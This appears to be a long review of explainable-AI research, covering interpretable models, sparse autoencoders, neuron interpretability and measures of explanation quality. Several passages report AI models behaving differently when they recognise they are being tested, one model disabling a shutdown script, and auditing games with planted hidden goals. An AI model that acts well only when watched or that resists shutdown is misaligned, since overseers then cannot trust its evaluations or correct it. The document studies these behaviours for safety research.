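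Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that nobody knows of an interpretable design for large language models, so there is nothing to compare them with, and Rudin's proposed rule would allow them. Rudin also helped write Moshkovitz's call for better foundations, so a person can want banks to stop using black boxes and also want better research on explaining the ones that remain. Other researchers also belong to more than one camp. Haufe, who wants formal definitions first, is an author of the paper by Afroogh and colleagues. Srinivas and Semenova both worked on the call for foundations and helped run a 2024 workshop on interpretable models.

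### Verification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues propose four lines of work to replace post-hoc explanation for end users. The main one, "Interactive AI", would involve experts in building a system and in testing and certifying its outputs. "AI Epistemology" would study when an AI output counts as scientific knowledge. "User-Sensible AI" would deliver verified outputs through suitable professionals, such as doctors for patients and child development specialists for children. "Model-Centered Interpretability" would keep the study of a model's internal workings, including mechanistic interpretability, as a tool for developers and researchers.

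Some researchers who hold this view compare AI with medicine. People have safely taken acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades because trials showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. They argue that a user can likewise rely on an AI output that a qualified expert has verified.

The comparison doesn't fit a refused loan applicant very well. A patient can often notice whether a painkiller has worked, but an applicant who never gets the loan can't show that they would have repaid it. If experts certify that 95% of the bank's refusals are justified, the applicant still doesn't know whether theirs is among the other 5%, or what to dispute if it is. Afroogh and colleagues list contesting incorrect decisions as a purpose of explanation, so their replacement for explanation should provide for it. An expert could review the case, but would need to find out why the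 model refused it.

Rudin's approach gives the applicant a better answer. A bank could use a model made up of rules and refuse a loan if any one of them applies. One rule might be "at least four bad past trades" (a trade is a credit account), and another "at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". Even if there were hundreds of rules, the bank would only have to show the applicant one that applied. That rule would be a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, although the applicant might be refused next time under another rule.

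Checking outputs can also miss a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's illness. Such a model can do well in tests and then fail at a hospital with different machines. Rudin opposes post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions, but says that even an explained black box would have revealed this problem. Afroogh and colleagues would leave finding such problems to developers. They also concede that expert verification may be slow, reflect the biases of the experts' disciplines, and come under the control of powerful interests.

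## The view that progress does not depend on agreement

Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks think they can make progress without first settling what an explanation is. They point to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Engineers found designs and training methods that worked long before anyone had a theory of why, and the theory is still incomplete. These researchers think explanation research could develop in the same way. They would try many methods, keep the useful ones and settle the definitions later.

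One argument for developing methods before definitions is that an early definition has to rest on guesses. The attribution method Pattern, for example, came seven years before Wilming and colleagues wrote down the requirement it meets. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who reject the practice-first view, describe two more arguments for it. The first is that many existing methods are broken, so a theory that refined them could be wasted effort. The second is that new methods give quick feedback, while foundational work may take years to produce anything a practitioner can use.

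They reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests for future methods, rather than theorems about existing ones. They also think the comparison with deep learning fails, because deep learning had a clear signal of success. In 2012, for example, a neural network won the ImageNet contest with an error rate of about 15%, against about 26% for the runner-up, so people could see which was better without a theory. They argue that explanation research has no such signal, so more methods will probably add to the confusion.

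This reply depends on the difference between agreeing on a theory and agreeing on a test. The ImageNet contestants had no shared theory of vision, but they shared a task and a set of photographs that people had already labelled. Deep learning therefore shows that a field can progress without an agreed theory, but not that it can do so without an agreed test. Srinivas asks whether researchers can do anything with these tools that is hard to do otherwise, and whether any of their quantified claims about models have held up. A test of explanation methods would have to answer both questions.

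Mechanistic interpretability is a good test of whether explanation research can progress without agreed definitions, because such progress should be most likely there. Many of its researchers defend it as a science of neural networks rather than a service to users, and Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work of that kind from their criticism.

### Rival meanings of "mechanistic"

Researchers don't agree on the name of their subject. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word. In the narrowest technical sense, research is mechanistic only if it makes a causal claim about how a network produces its output. A broader technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural: one refers to the work of a particular community, which developed alongside an older group of interpretability researchers in language processing, and the other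 covers all interpretability research.

Suppose an engineer finds a pattern of activity that appears in a bank's neural network whenever an applicant has recently missed a payment. This finding is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but it is mechanistic in the narrow sense only if the engineer changes the pattern and the predicted risk changes as a result. Two researchers could therefore both describe the same pattern as a mechanistic finding while making claims of very different strength.

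### A number that went up

For several years much of the field shared a method and a way of scoring it. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons, the basic computing units of a network, are not natural units for people to understand, because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

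A common design of sparse autoencoder learns by making this sum as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x is the list of numbers for the network's activity at one point, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of that list from its features. The first term measures the error, and λ sets the penalty for using another feature. Researchers could therefore compare two autoencoders by checking which had the smaller error with the same number of active features.

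This looked like the signal that deep learning had. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that improved the score. They now regard this work as a tactical mistake. A perfect reconstruction would have been very valuable, but they didn't know how small an imperfect autoencoder's error had to be for it to be useful, or what anyone could use it for.

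Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that the score can be badly misleading. They built artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew which ones should be recovered. Three of four leading designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, or whether it has any, so the same failure would be hard to notice there.

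### Practical tests against simpler methods

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same DeepMind team, tried a different kind of test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders will one day help with ambitious tasks, they should already be able to do something that simpler tools cannot. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

The simpler tool was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activity at one layer of the network, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team compared it with probes that used only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the autoencoder probes to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with few features should be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data, such as punctuation that is more common in harmful requests.

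They trained the probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and kept back 3,850 of a different kind for the main test. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. The team used four jailbreaks in training and two others in the test. They also made harmless requests look harmful, for example by asking the model only to count the words in a dangerous-looking text.

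The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

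Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity instead of the activity itself. This barely lowered the score on familiar requests, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and by 0.039 with the retrained ones. The autoencoders had evidently lost information the task needed. The team still can't say whether better training would fix this, or whether "harmful intent" is too vague a concept to be captured by a few features in the model.

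The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders, as the team acknowledges. While building the dataset, they found that one of the best features for detecting harmless requests responded to question marks, because all the questions were in the harmless set and the harmful set consisted of instructions. They corrected the dataset, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Other teams reached similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes tests on many datasets. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent gain. Simple methods could also find accidental patterns like the question marks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough simple method for comparison.

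*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. In two sizes of Gemma 2, writing an instruction in the prompt controlled the model's behaviour better than any method that altered its internals. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

These results weaken the claim that explanation research has no empirical signal, since they were clear enough for the DeepMind team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But they came from tasks with labelled answers chosen in advance, and the autoencoders' own score had not indicated a problem. Nanda and colleagues still rate autoencoders highly for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has stored facts about. Tasks with preset labels are bound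 to undervalue a tool that makes such discoveries.

### Whether neurons were readable all along

In 2026 several teams reopened the question that sparse autoencoders were meant to answer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons form a set of features as sparse as an autoencoder's. In October Cammarata went much further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence.

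A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each as a separate "pole". In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

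The models, the tools and the meaning of "interpretable" all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the increase doesn't measure progress on one scale. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one function that grew, but a researcher who compared only the texts could count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and doesn't think the figure matters much.

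Researchers at Anthropic shifted from asking what activates a neuron to asking what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active both for a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron has two unrelated jobs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. When they judged neurons by output, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

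A companion paper to Cammarata's essay makes claims that other people can check. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons and gave them to a second model, which used only the description to predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

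Within three weeks, a pseudonymous group had tested the first claim on other models. In the post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) kept the limit of 2.9% and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within it. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons per token (a word or piece of a word).

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
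|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Even if every one of those neurons has a clear function, nobody can read 286,000 of them to find out why a model chose one word. Cammarata's 90% figure could therefore be right, and a large model's decisions could still be hard to follow. The group has announced a separate test of that figure.

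This exchange supports the practice-first view better than the years of work on autoencoder scores do. The two teams did not share a definition of an explanation, but one published a measurable claim and the other used the same limit to show where the claim became less reassuring. The word "clean" still caused problems, because Cammarata uses it mainly for neurons whose functions make sense, while inneratom-ai tested how few neurons a model needs.

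### The turn to practical tools

In light of the autoencoder results, Nanda and colleagues gave up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. They now advise researchers to choose a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks a goal the researchers have for future ones. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and checking after about two weeks whether a new idea shows signs of working.

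Their main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour, which goes against the developers' intentions, had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. When researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the network's activity associated with recognising a test and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Looking inside the model revealed something the ordinary tests had missed, which is a reasonable answer to the first of Srinivas's questions. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple direction.

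Sometimes the simplest way to explain a model's behaviour is to read its output and change its prompt, without examining its internals. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

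Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities in a similar way. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly in response to demand for such research. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. Several models have also behaved badly towards real people and systems, and investigators need to know why.

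One of the new tools translates a network's activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe a piece of activity and a second to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Both models are rewarded according to how accurate the reconstruction is. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but had not said so, and the researchers used other methods to check these findings.

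Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the describing model may invent the thoughts an auditor is looking for, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity led to which words. It also argues that once researchers have to beat simple methods on a task, the methods that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

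That second objection has some merit. Nanda and colleagues accept that the most important discoveries may come from open-ended research whose value nobody could have predicted, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. They also report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result but not much help in finding one. A young field can probably pursue both open-ended research and research guided by objective tasks, provided that someone eventually checks the results.

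### What could serve as a common yardstick

Influence on other researchers is one possible sign of progress. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) studied this influence in language processing, using a citation network of more than 185,000 papers built around two leading conferences and a survey of 138 people in the field. Other researchers often cited interpretability work, and many said it mattered for their own. New methods often drew on its findings, but the most influential papers outside interpretability tended to cite those findings without being driven by them. These results show that people use the research, but mistaken findings can be popular too. For example, the cat-and-car neuron influenced years of work that Cammarata now thinks rested partly on a misreading.

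The auditing game is a better candidate. One group of researchers trains a hidden goal or fault into a model, and another group, who don't know what it is, tries to find it. As with an ImageNet photograph, there is a known answer to check against. Suppose engineers train a copy of a bank's network to add risk for applicants from one postcode. Some auditors get a tool for looking inside the network, while others can only submit invented applications and compare the results. If the auditors with the tool find the postcode more often or much sooner, researchers can conclude that the tool was useful without having to define "explanation".

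Researchers have begun to converge on tests like this. Nanda and colleagues recommend them as a way to measure understanding itself. On an automated version, AI agents with natural language autoencoders beat agents without them. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that ordinary neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in retrained models. A shared contest would need to give every team the same models and hidden faults, with new faults each time so that nobody could tune a tool to the old ones. It would also need to include strong simple methods for comparison, since such comparisons have repeatedly erased the apparent gains of sparse autoencoders.

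Even then, a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now", which could do very well on a poorly designed test and still miss real deception. An auditing game also tests only one use of explanations. A tool that reliably led engineers to the postcode would be a success, but the result wouldn't show whether a refused applicant could understand the reason or act on it.

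## Whether measures of explanation quality agree

An auditing game has a known right answer because someone planted the fault. For most models, nobody knows what a correct explanation would contain, so researchers use proxy measures. If these measures ranked explanation methods the same way, researchers could pick the best method without agreeing on what an explanation is.

Many papers have used no measure of explanation quality. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed work from twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, including 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. One in three of these relied only on a few examples that looked convincing. Another 58% measured quality numerically, 22% ran a user study, and some did both.

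Nauta and colleagues divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties.

| Property | What it means |
|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true to the model |
| Completeness | It covers much of the model's behaviour |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another |
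| Covariate complexity | It uses features that people can understand |
| Compactness | It is short |
| Composition | Its format and organisation make it clear |
| Confidence | It includes accurate information about uncertainty |
| Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise |
| Coherence | It fits what people already know or believe |
| Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it |

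Most of the papers with numerical tests covered only one or two properties, and coherence was among the most often tested. Coherence is a poor substitute for correctness. For the chest X-ray network that had picked up on the word "portable", a correct explanation would highlight that word and look wrong to a doctor, who might accept an incorrect explanation that highlighted the lungs.

### Three tests of faithfulness

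To test faithfulness, which Nauta and colleagues call correctness, researchers have to change something and watch what happens.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps by replacing a trained image network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the map each time. Replacing all the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't have depended on it.

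The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which shows how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. For a model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new map. In the experiment, gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method based on the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM didn't change, however many of the network's weights the team replaced. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network.

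This test assumes that an explanation should depend on the weights, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that researchers can measure how similar two maps are, and this assumption caused more problems. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. In its maps of a bird, the bird was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. The pixel rankings also stayed similar when the team ignored plus and minus signs, but when they included the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends on how researchers compare the maps. Even a clear pass proves little, because a map can change when the weights are randomised and be wrong both before and after.

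In the deletion test, a researcher replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with a neutral value such as grey, runs the model again, and continues down the ranking. If the output falls steeply, the ranking gets a good score. The test takes little compute and needs no access to the weights, but it assumes that the output falls because the model has lost information it was using. A photograph full of grey holes is unlike the training data, so the holes themselves may lower the output.

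Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that a network can fail on altered pictures mainly because it has never seen any like them. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there.

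Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top 10%, say, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with larger fractions, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

Hooker and colleagues checked the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative. They deliberately ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they deleted useless features, so the worst ranking looked like a good one. Accuracy held until all 12 were deleted when they retrained the model.

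ROAR retrains the network, and the new network may use different information from the original, so the test no longer measures faithfulness to the model the researchers want to explain. It can also miss important features that duplicate each other. If a bank's data contain both monthly and annual salary, the retrained model's accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

The results of ROAR and weight randomisation don't line up.

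| Method | Randomising the weights | Deleting pixels and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | No better than a random ranking |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on how researchers compare the maps | No better than a random ranking |
| Guided Backprop | Fails | No better than a random ranking |

Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random on ROAR. The original SmoothGrad, which averages the copies, did worse than a single map. The two results for the gradient are compatible, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight pixels that a new network doesn't need. But the two tests would give different impressions to someone deciding whether to use gradients.

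### An approval with two sufficient reasons

Reasonable measures of explanation quality can disagree even on a model with only two inputs. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (approve) if an applicant owns a home or has a guarantor, and 0 otherwise. One applicant has both, so both inputs are 1 and the output is 1.

An engineer could measure how much the home matters by setting that input to 0 and leaving the other alone. The output is still 1, so the change is 1 − 1 = 0. Removing only the guarantor also changes nothing. Both inputs get a score of 0, although the applicant would have been refused with neither a home nor a guarantor.

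Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, give a different result. The engineer starts with an applicant who has neither the home nor the guarantor and adds them in both possible orders. Whichever is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each therefore has an average contribution of (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the whole difference in output between having both and having neither.

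Both calculations are correct. The removal score is useful to an applicant who is thinking of selling the home and wants to know whether they would still be approved. The Shapley values divide the credit for the approval between two facts, either of which would have been enough for approval on its own.

The Shapley values also depend on the starting point, which in SHAP is normally the model's average output. Suppose half of all applicants own a home, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent. The bank then approves three-quarters of applicants, so the average output is 0.75. Whichever fact is added first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25 / 2 = 0.125.

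Deleting an input and retraining gives yet another result. A model retrained without home ownership can still predict the bank's decision for everyone with a guarantor. For the other half, both decisions are equally common, so the model's overall accuracy is 75%, compared with 100% for a model with both inputs.

| Question | Result for each input |
|---|---|
| Would the output change if this input alone were 0? | 0 |
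| What is its share of the difference from an applicant with neither? | 0.5 |
| What is its share of the difference from the average applicant? | 0.125 |
| How much accuracy would a new model lose without it? | 25 percentage points |

A measure of explanation quality has to favour one of these questions. One common check, which Nauta and colleagues call single deletion, compares each feature's score with the change in output when only that feature is missing. It would count the Shapley value of 0.5 as an error. A check that the scores add up to the difference in output would instead count the two zeros as an error, so a researcher's choice of measure can decide which method scores better.

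### What data scientists did about conflicting explanations

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies about how often explanation methods disagree in practice. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw scores can't be compared, since LIME's are weights in a simple model and SHAP's are shares of a prediction. They cared more about whether two methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same sign.

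The team turned these remarks into six measures. Suppose LIME's top three features for a refused applicant are income, credit history and debts, while SHAP's are credit history, income and age. The lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. No shared feature has the same position in both, so their rank agreement is 0. Sign agreement counts the shared features that push the prediction in the same direction, and signed rank agreement counts only those that also have the same position. The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the methods order a set of features chosen by the user.

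Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that one method's ranking of the features was partly the reverse of the other's. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were whole segments of a picture, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of only 0.001.

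Some of the apparent agreement arises because the lists being compared contain most of the features. The COMPAS data have seven features, and the team compared the top five. Any two lists of five from seven must share at least three, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and it would average about 0.71 for lists chosen at random.

In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and chose which to rely on when the two disagreed. They chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it, and Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, in 7%. Their reasons included a method's theory or publication date (33%), a match with their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition has the same problem as coherence, because the more plausible explanation may be the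 less faithful one.

The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners either resolved disagreements with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. The figure comes from the 14 participants who had noticed disagreements in their own work, of whom seven had a rule of thumb, five had no method, and two used another measure such as fidelity. That sample is too small to generalise from, but Moshkovitz and colleagues found similar difficulties in a later survey of 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen struggled to check the quality of explanations, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

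One response is to make the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control while training a model. Reducing disagreement would spare a bank some conflicting explanations, but agreement is weak evidence of correctness. For example, two methods that both trace outlines will agree about every photograph, whatever the network does.

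### Testing the tests

Later researchers have examined the measures themselves, especially ROAR. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) recounts work by Rong and colleagues, who found that ROAR ranked methods differently depending on whether they deleted the most or the least relevant pixels first. They proposed ROAD (remove and debias), a test that needs less computation because it involves no retraining. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both tests, so a method's score may partly reflect how blurred its maps are.

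The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the answer. If a method highlights every pixel of a dog, deleting them leaves a dog-shaped hole, which a retrained network could learn to recognise. Accuracy would then stay high, and the map would score badly even though it had found the right pixels. Nauta and colleagues describe several attempts to fix this, including filling the gap with realistic image content.

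Two measures can also respond differently to the same damage to a network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight-randomisation test while tracking infidelity and max-sensitivity. Infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the change in output when the input changes, rose sharply once two or three layers had randomised weights. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much the explanation can change when the input changes slightly, barely moved. An explanation can be just as stable for a network with randomised weights as for a working one, so a good stability score does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

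Fidelity, meaning how often a simple model's outputs match the original's, has a similar weakness, as Rudin argued about ProPublica's model of COMPAS scores. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments by Guidotti on models whose correct explanations were known. Focusing on high fidelity could be misleading in these experiments, because the explanation methods missed relevant features or weighted them wrongly.

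Stefanowski also finds contradictions among the measures for counterfactual explanations. For example, one explanation might tell an applicant to raise their income by £15,000, while another suggests smaller changes to income, savings and debt. The first changes fewer features, but the second may be more plausible because it describes someone more like the bank's real successful applicants. Stefanowski's team generates explanations with several methods and discards any that another explanation matches or beats on every measure and clearly beats on at least one. Both explanations in the example would remain after this step. The team then picks the remaining explanation closest to an ideal score on all the measures, but someone still has to decide which measures to include.

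### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better tests will help less if no method can meet every reasonable requirement. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that a large family of methods can't guarantee an answer to one of the most common questions about a model, which is how its output would change if a feature changed.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model's output is a sum of separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

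The theorem also has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question within that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of ordinary neural networks of moderate size.

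An invented bank model with income as its only feature illustrates the proof. The baseline is an income of £50,000, where the approval score is 0.6. The applicant earns £30,000 and has a score of 0.4, so completeness requires the attribution to be 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. In one version of the model, the score rises steadily between £28,000 and £32,000. In another, it falls across that range and recovers later. The attribution is −0.2 in both versions, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning another £1,000 would raise the score.

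Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test that tries to distinguish two kinds of behaviour using only the attribution. For any such test,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it detects nothing when the behaviour is absent. Each is the lowest value across all the models in the set. A coin flip scores 0.5 on both and reaches the limit, so no test based on these attributions can guarantee better results than guessing.

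A worst-case theorem does not rule out that methods work well on the models people train in practice. The team therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

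The theorem doesn't show that SHAP miscalculates Shapley values, and attributions still have some uses. If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a sufficiently small change to the input, the gradient describes how the output responds. A user with access to the model can also test many altered inputs. In one of the paper's examples, ten pixels can each vary by 5%, the output can't change faster than a known limit, and the user wants to detect changes of more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model would detect more than 90% of such cases with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach suits narrow questions best.

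Other theorems show that desirable properties can conflict. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues about applicants near a boundary where the best advice switches from raising a feature to lowering it. Correct advice changes abruptly there, but a continuous method's advice can only change gradually, so the method can fail for the applicants closest to a different result.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. In the earlier example of monthly and annual salary, two equally accurate models may differ in which figure they rely on more. A faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each model, while a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both. The bank could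 avoid the conflict by reporting a tie, but then the ranking would be incomplete.

### Error or a difference of purpose

Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found seems to come from the methods having different purposes. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. To see why, suppose a linear model adds two risk points for each missed payment and one for each open account, and an applicant has one missed payment and ten accounts. The gradient is 2 for missed payments and 1 for accounts, and SmoothGrad gives the same values because averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input doesn't change it. Gradient × Input gives 2 and 10, as does Integrated Gradients if it starts from zero.

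An applicant who wants to avoid adding to their risk should look at the gradient, because another missed payment would raise it more than another account would. Someone who wants to know where the current 12 points came from should look at the other pair, because the accounts contributed 10 of them. If a tool showed both answers under the heading "feature importance", a data scientist could easily think one was wrong.

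This explanation doesn't account for every conflict. Guided Backprop fails for any purpose that depends on what the network learned, including debugging. If two programs estimate the same Shapley values for the same model and baseline but get clearly different results, at least one is inaccurate. The tests can also be wrong, for example when grey holes in an image confuse the network. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to work in the order Haufe and colleagues propose, first defining the question and then testing methods on problems with known answers.

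Researchers can use measures to settle disputes once they agree on what an explanation is for, but measures can't replace that agreement. In spring 2025, twenty researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to design experiments that other teams could reuse. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) report the results in *Explainability in Focus*. One participant, Timo Speith, had searched 160 publications and found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations.

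The group matched criteria to uses. For an audit, it recommended checking whether the auditor really understands the system, whether the explanations are faithful and stable, and whether they cover enough cases. It also included the auditor's own trust in the system, which is an odd choice because a misleading explanation can increase trust too. For improving a model, it recommended comparing the improvements experts make with and without explanations.

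Choosing a measure remains difficult within each use. The group suggested testing faithfulness by altering the parts an explanation identifies and checking whether the output changes. If an engineer altered one part at a time, this test would wrongly indicate that neither the home nor the guarantor affected the approval.

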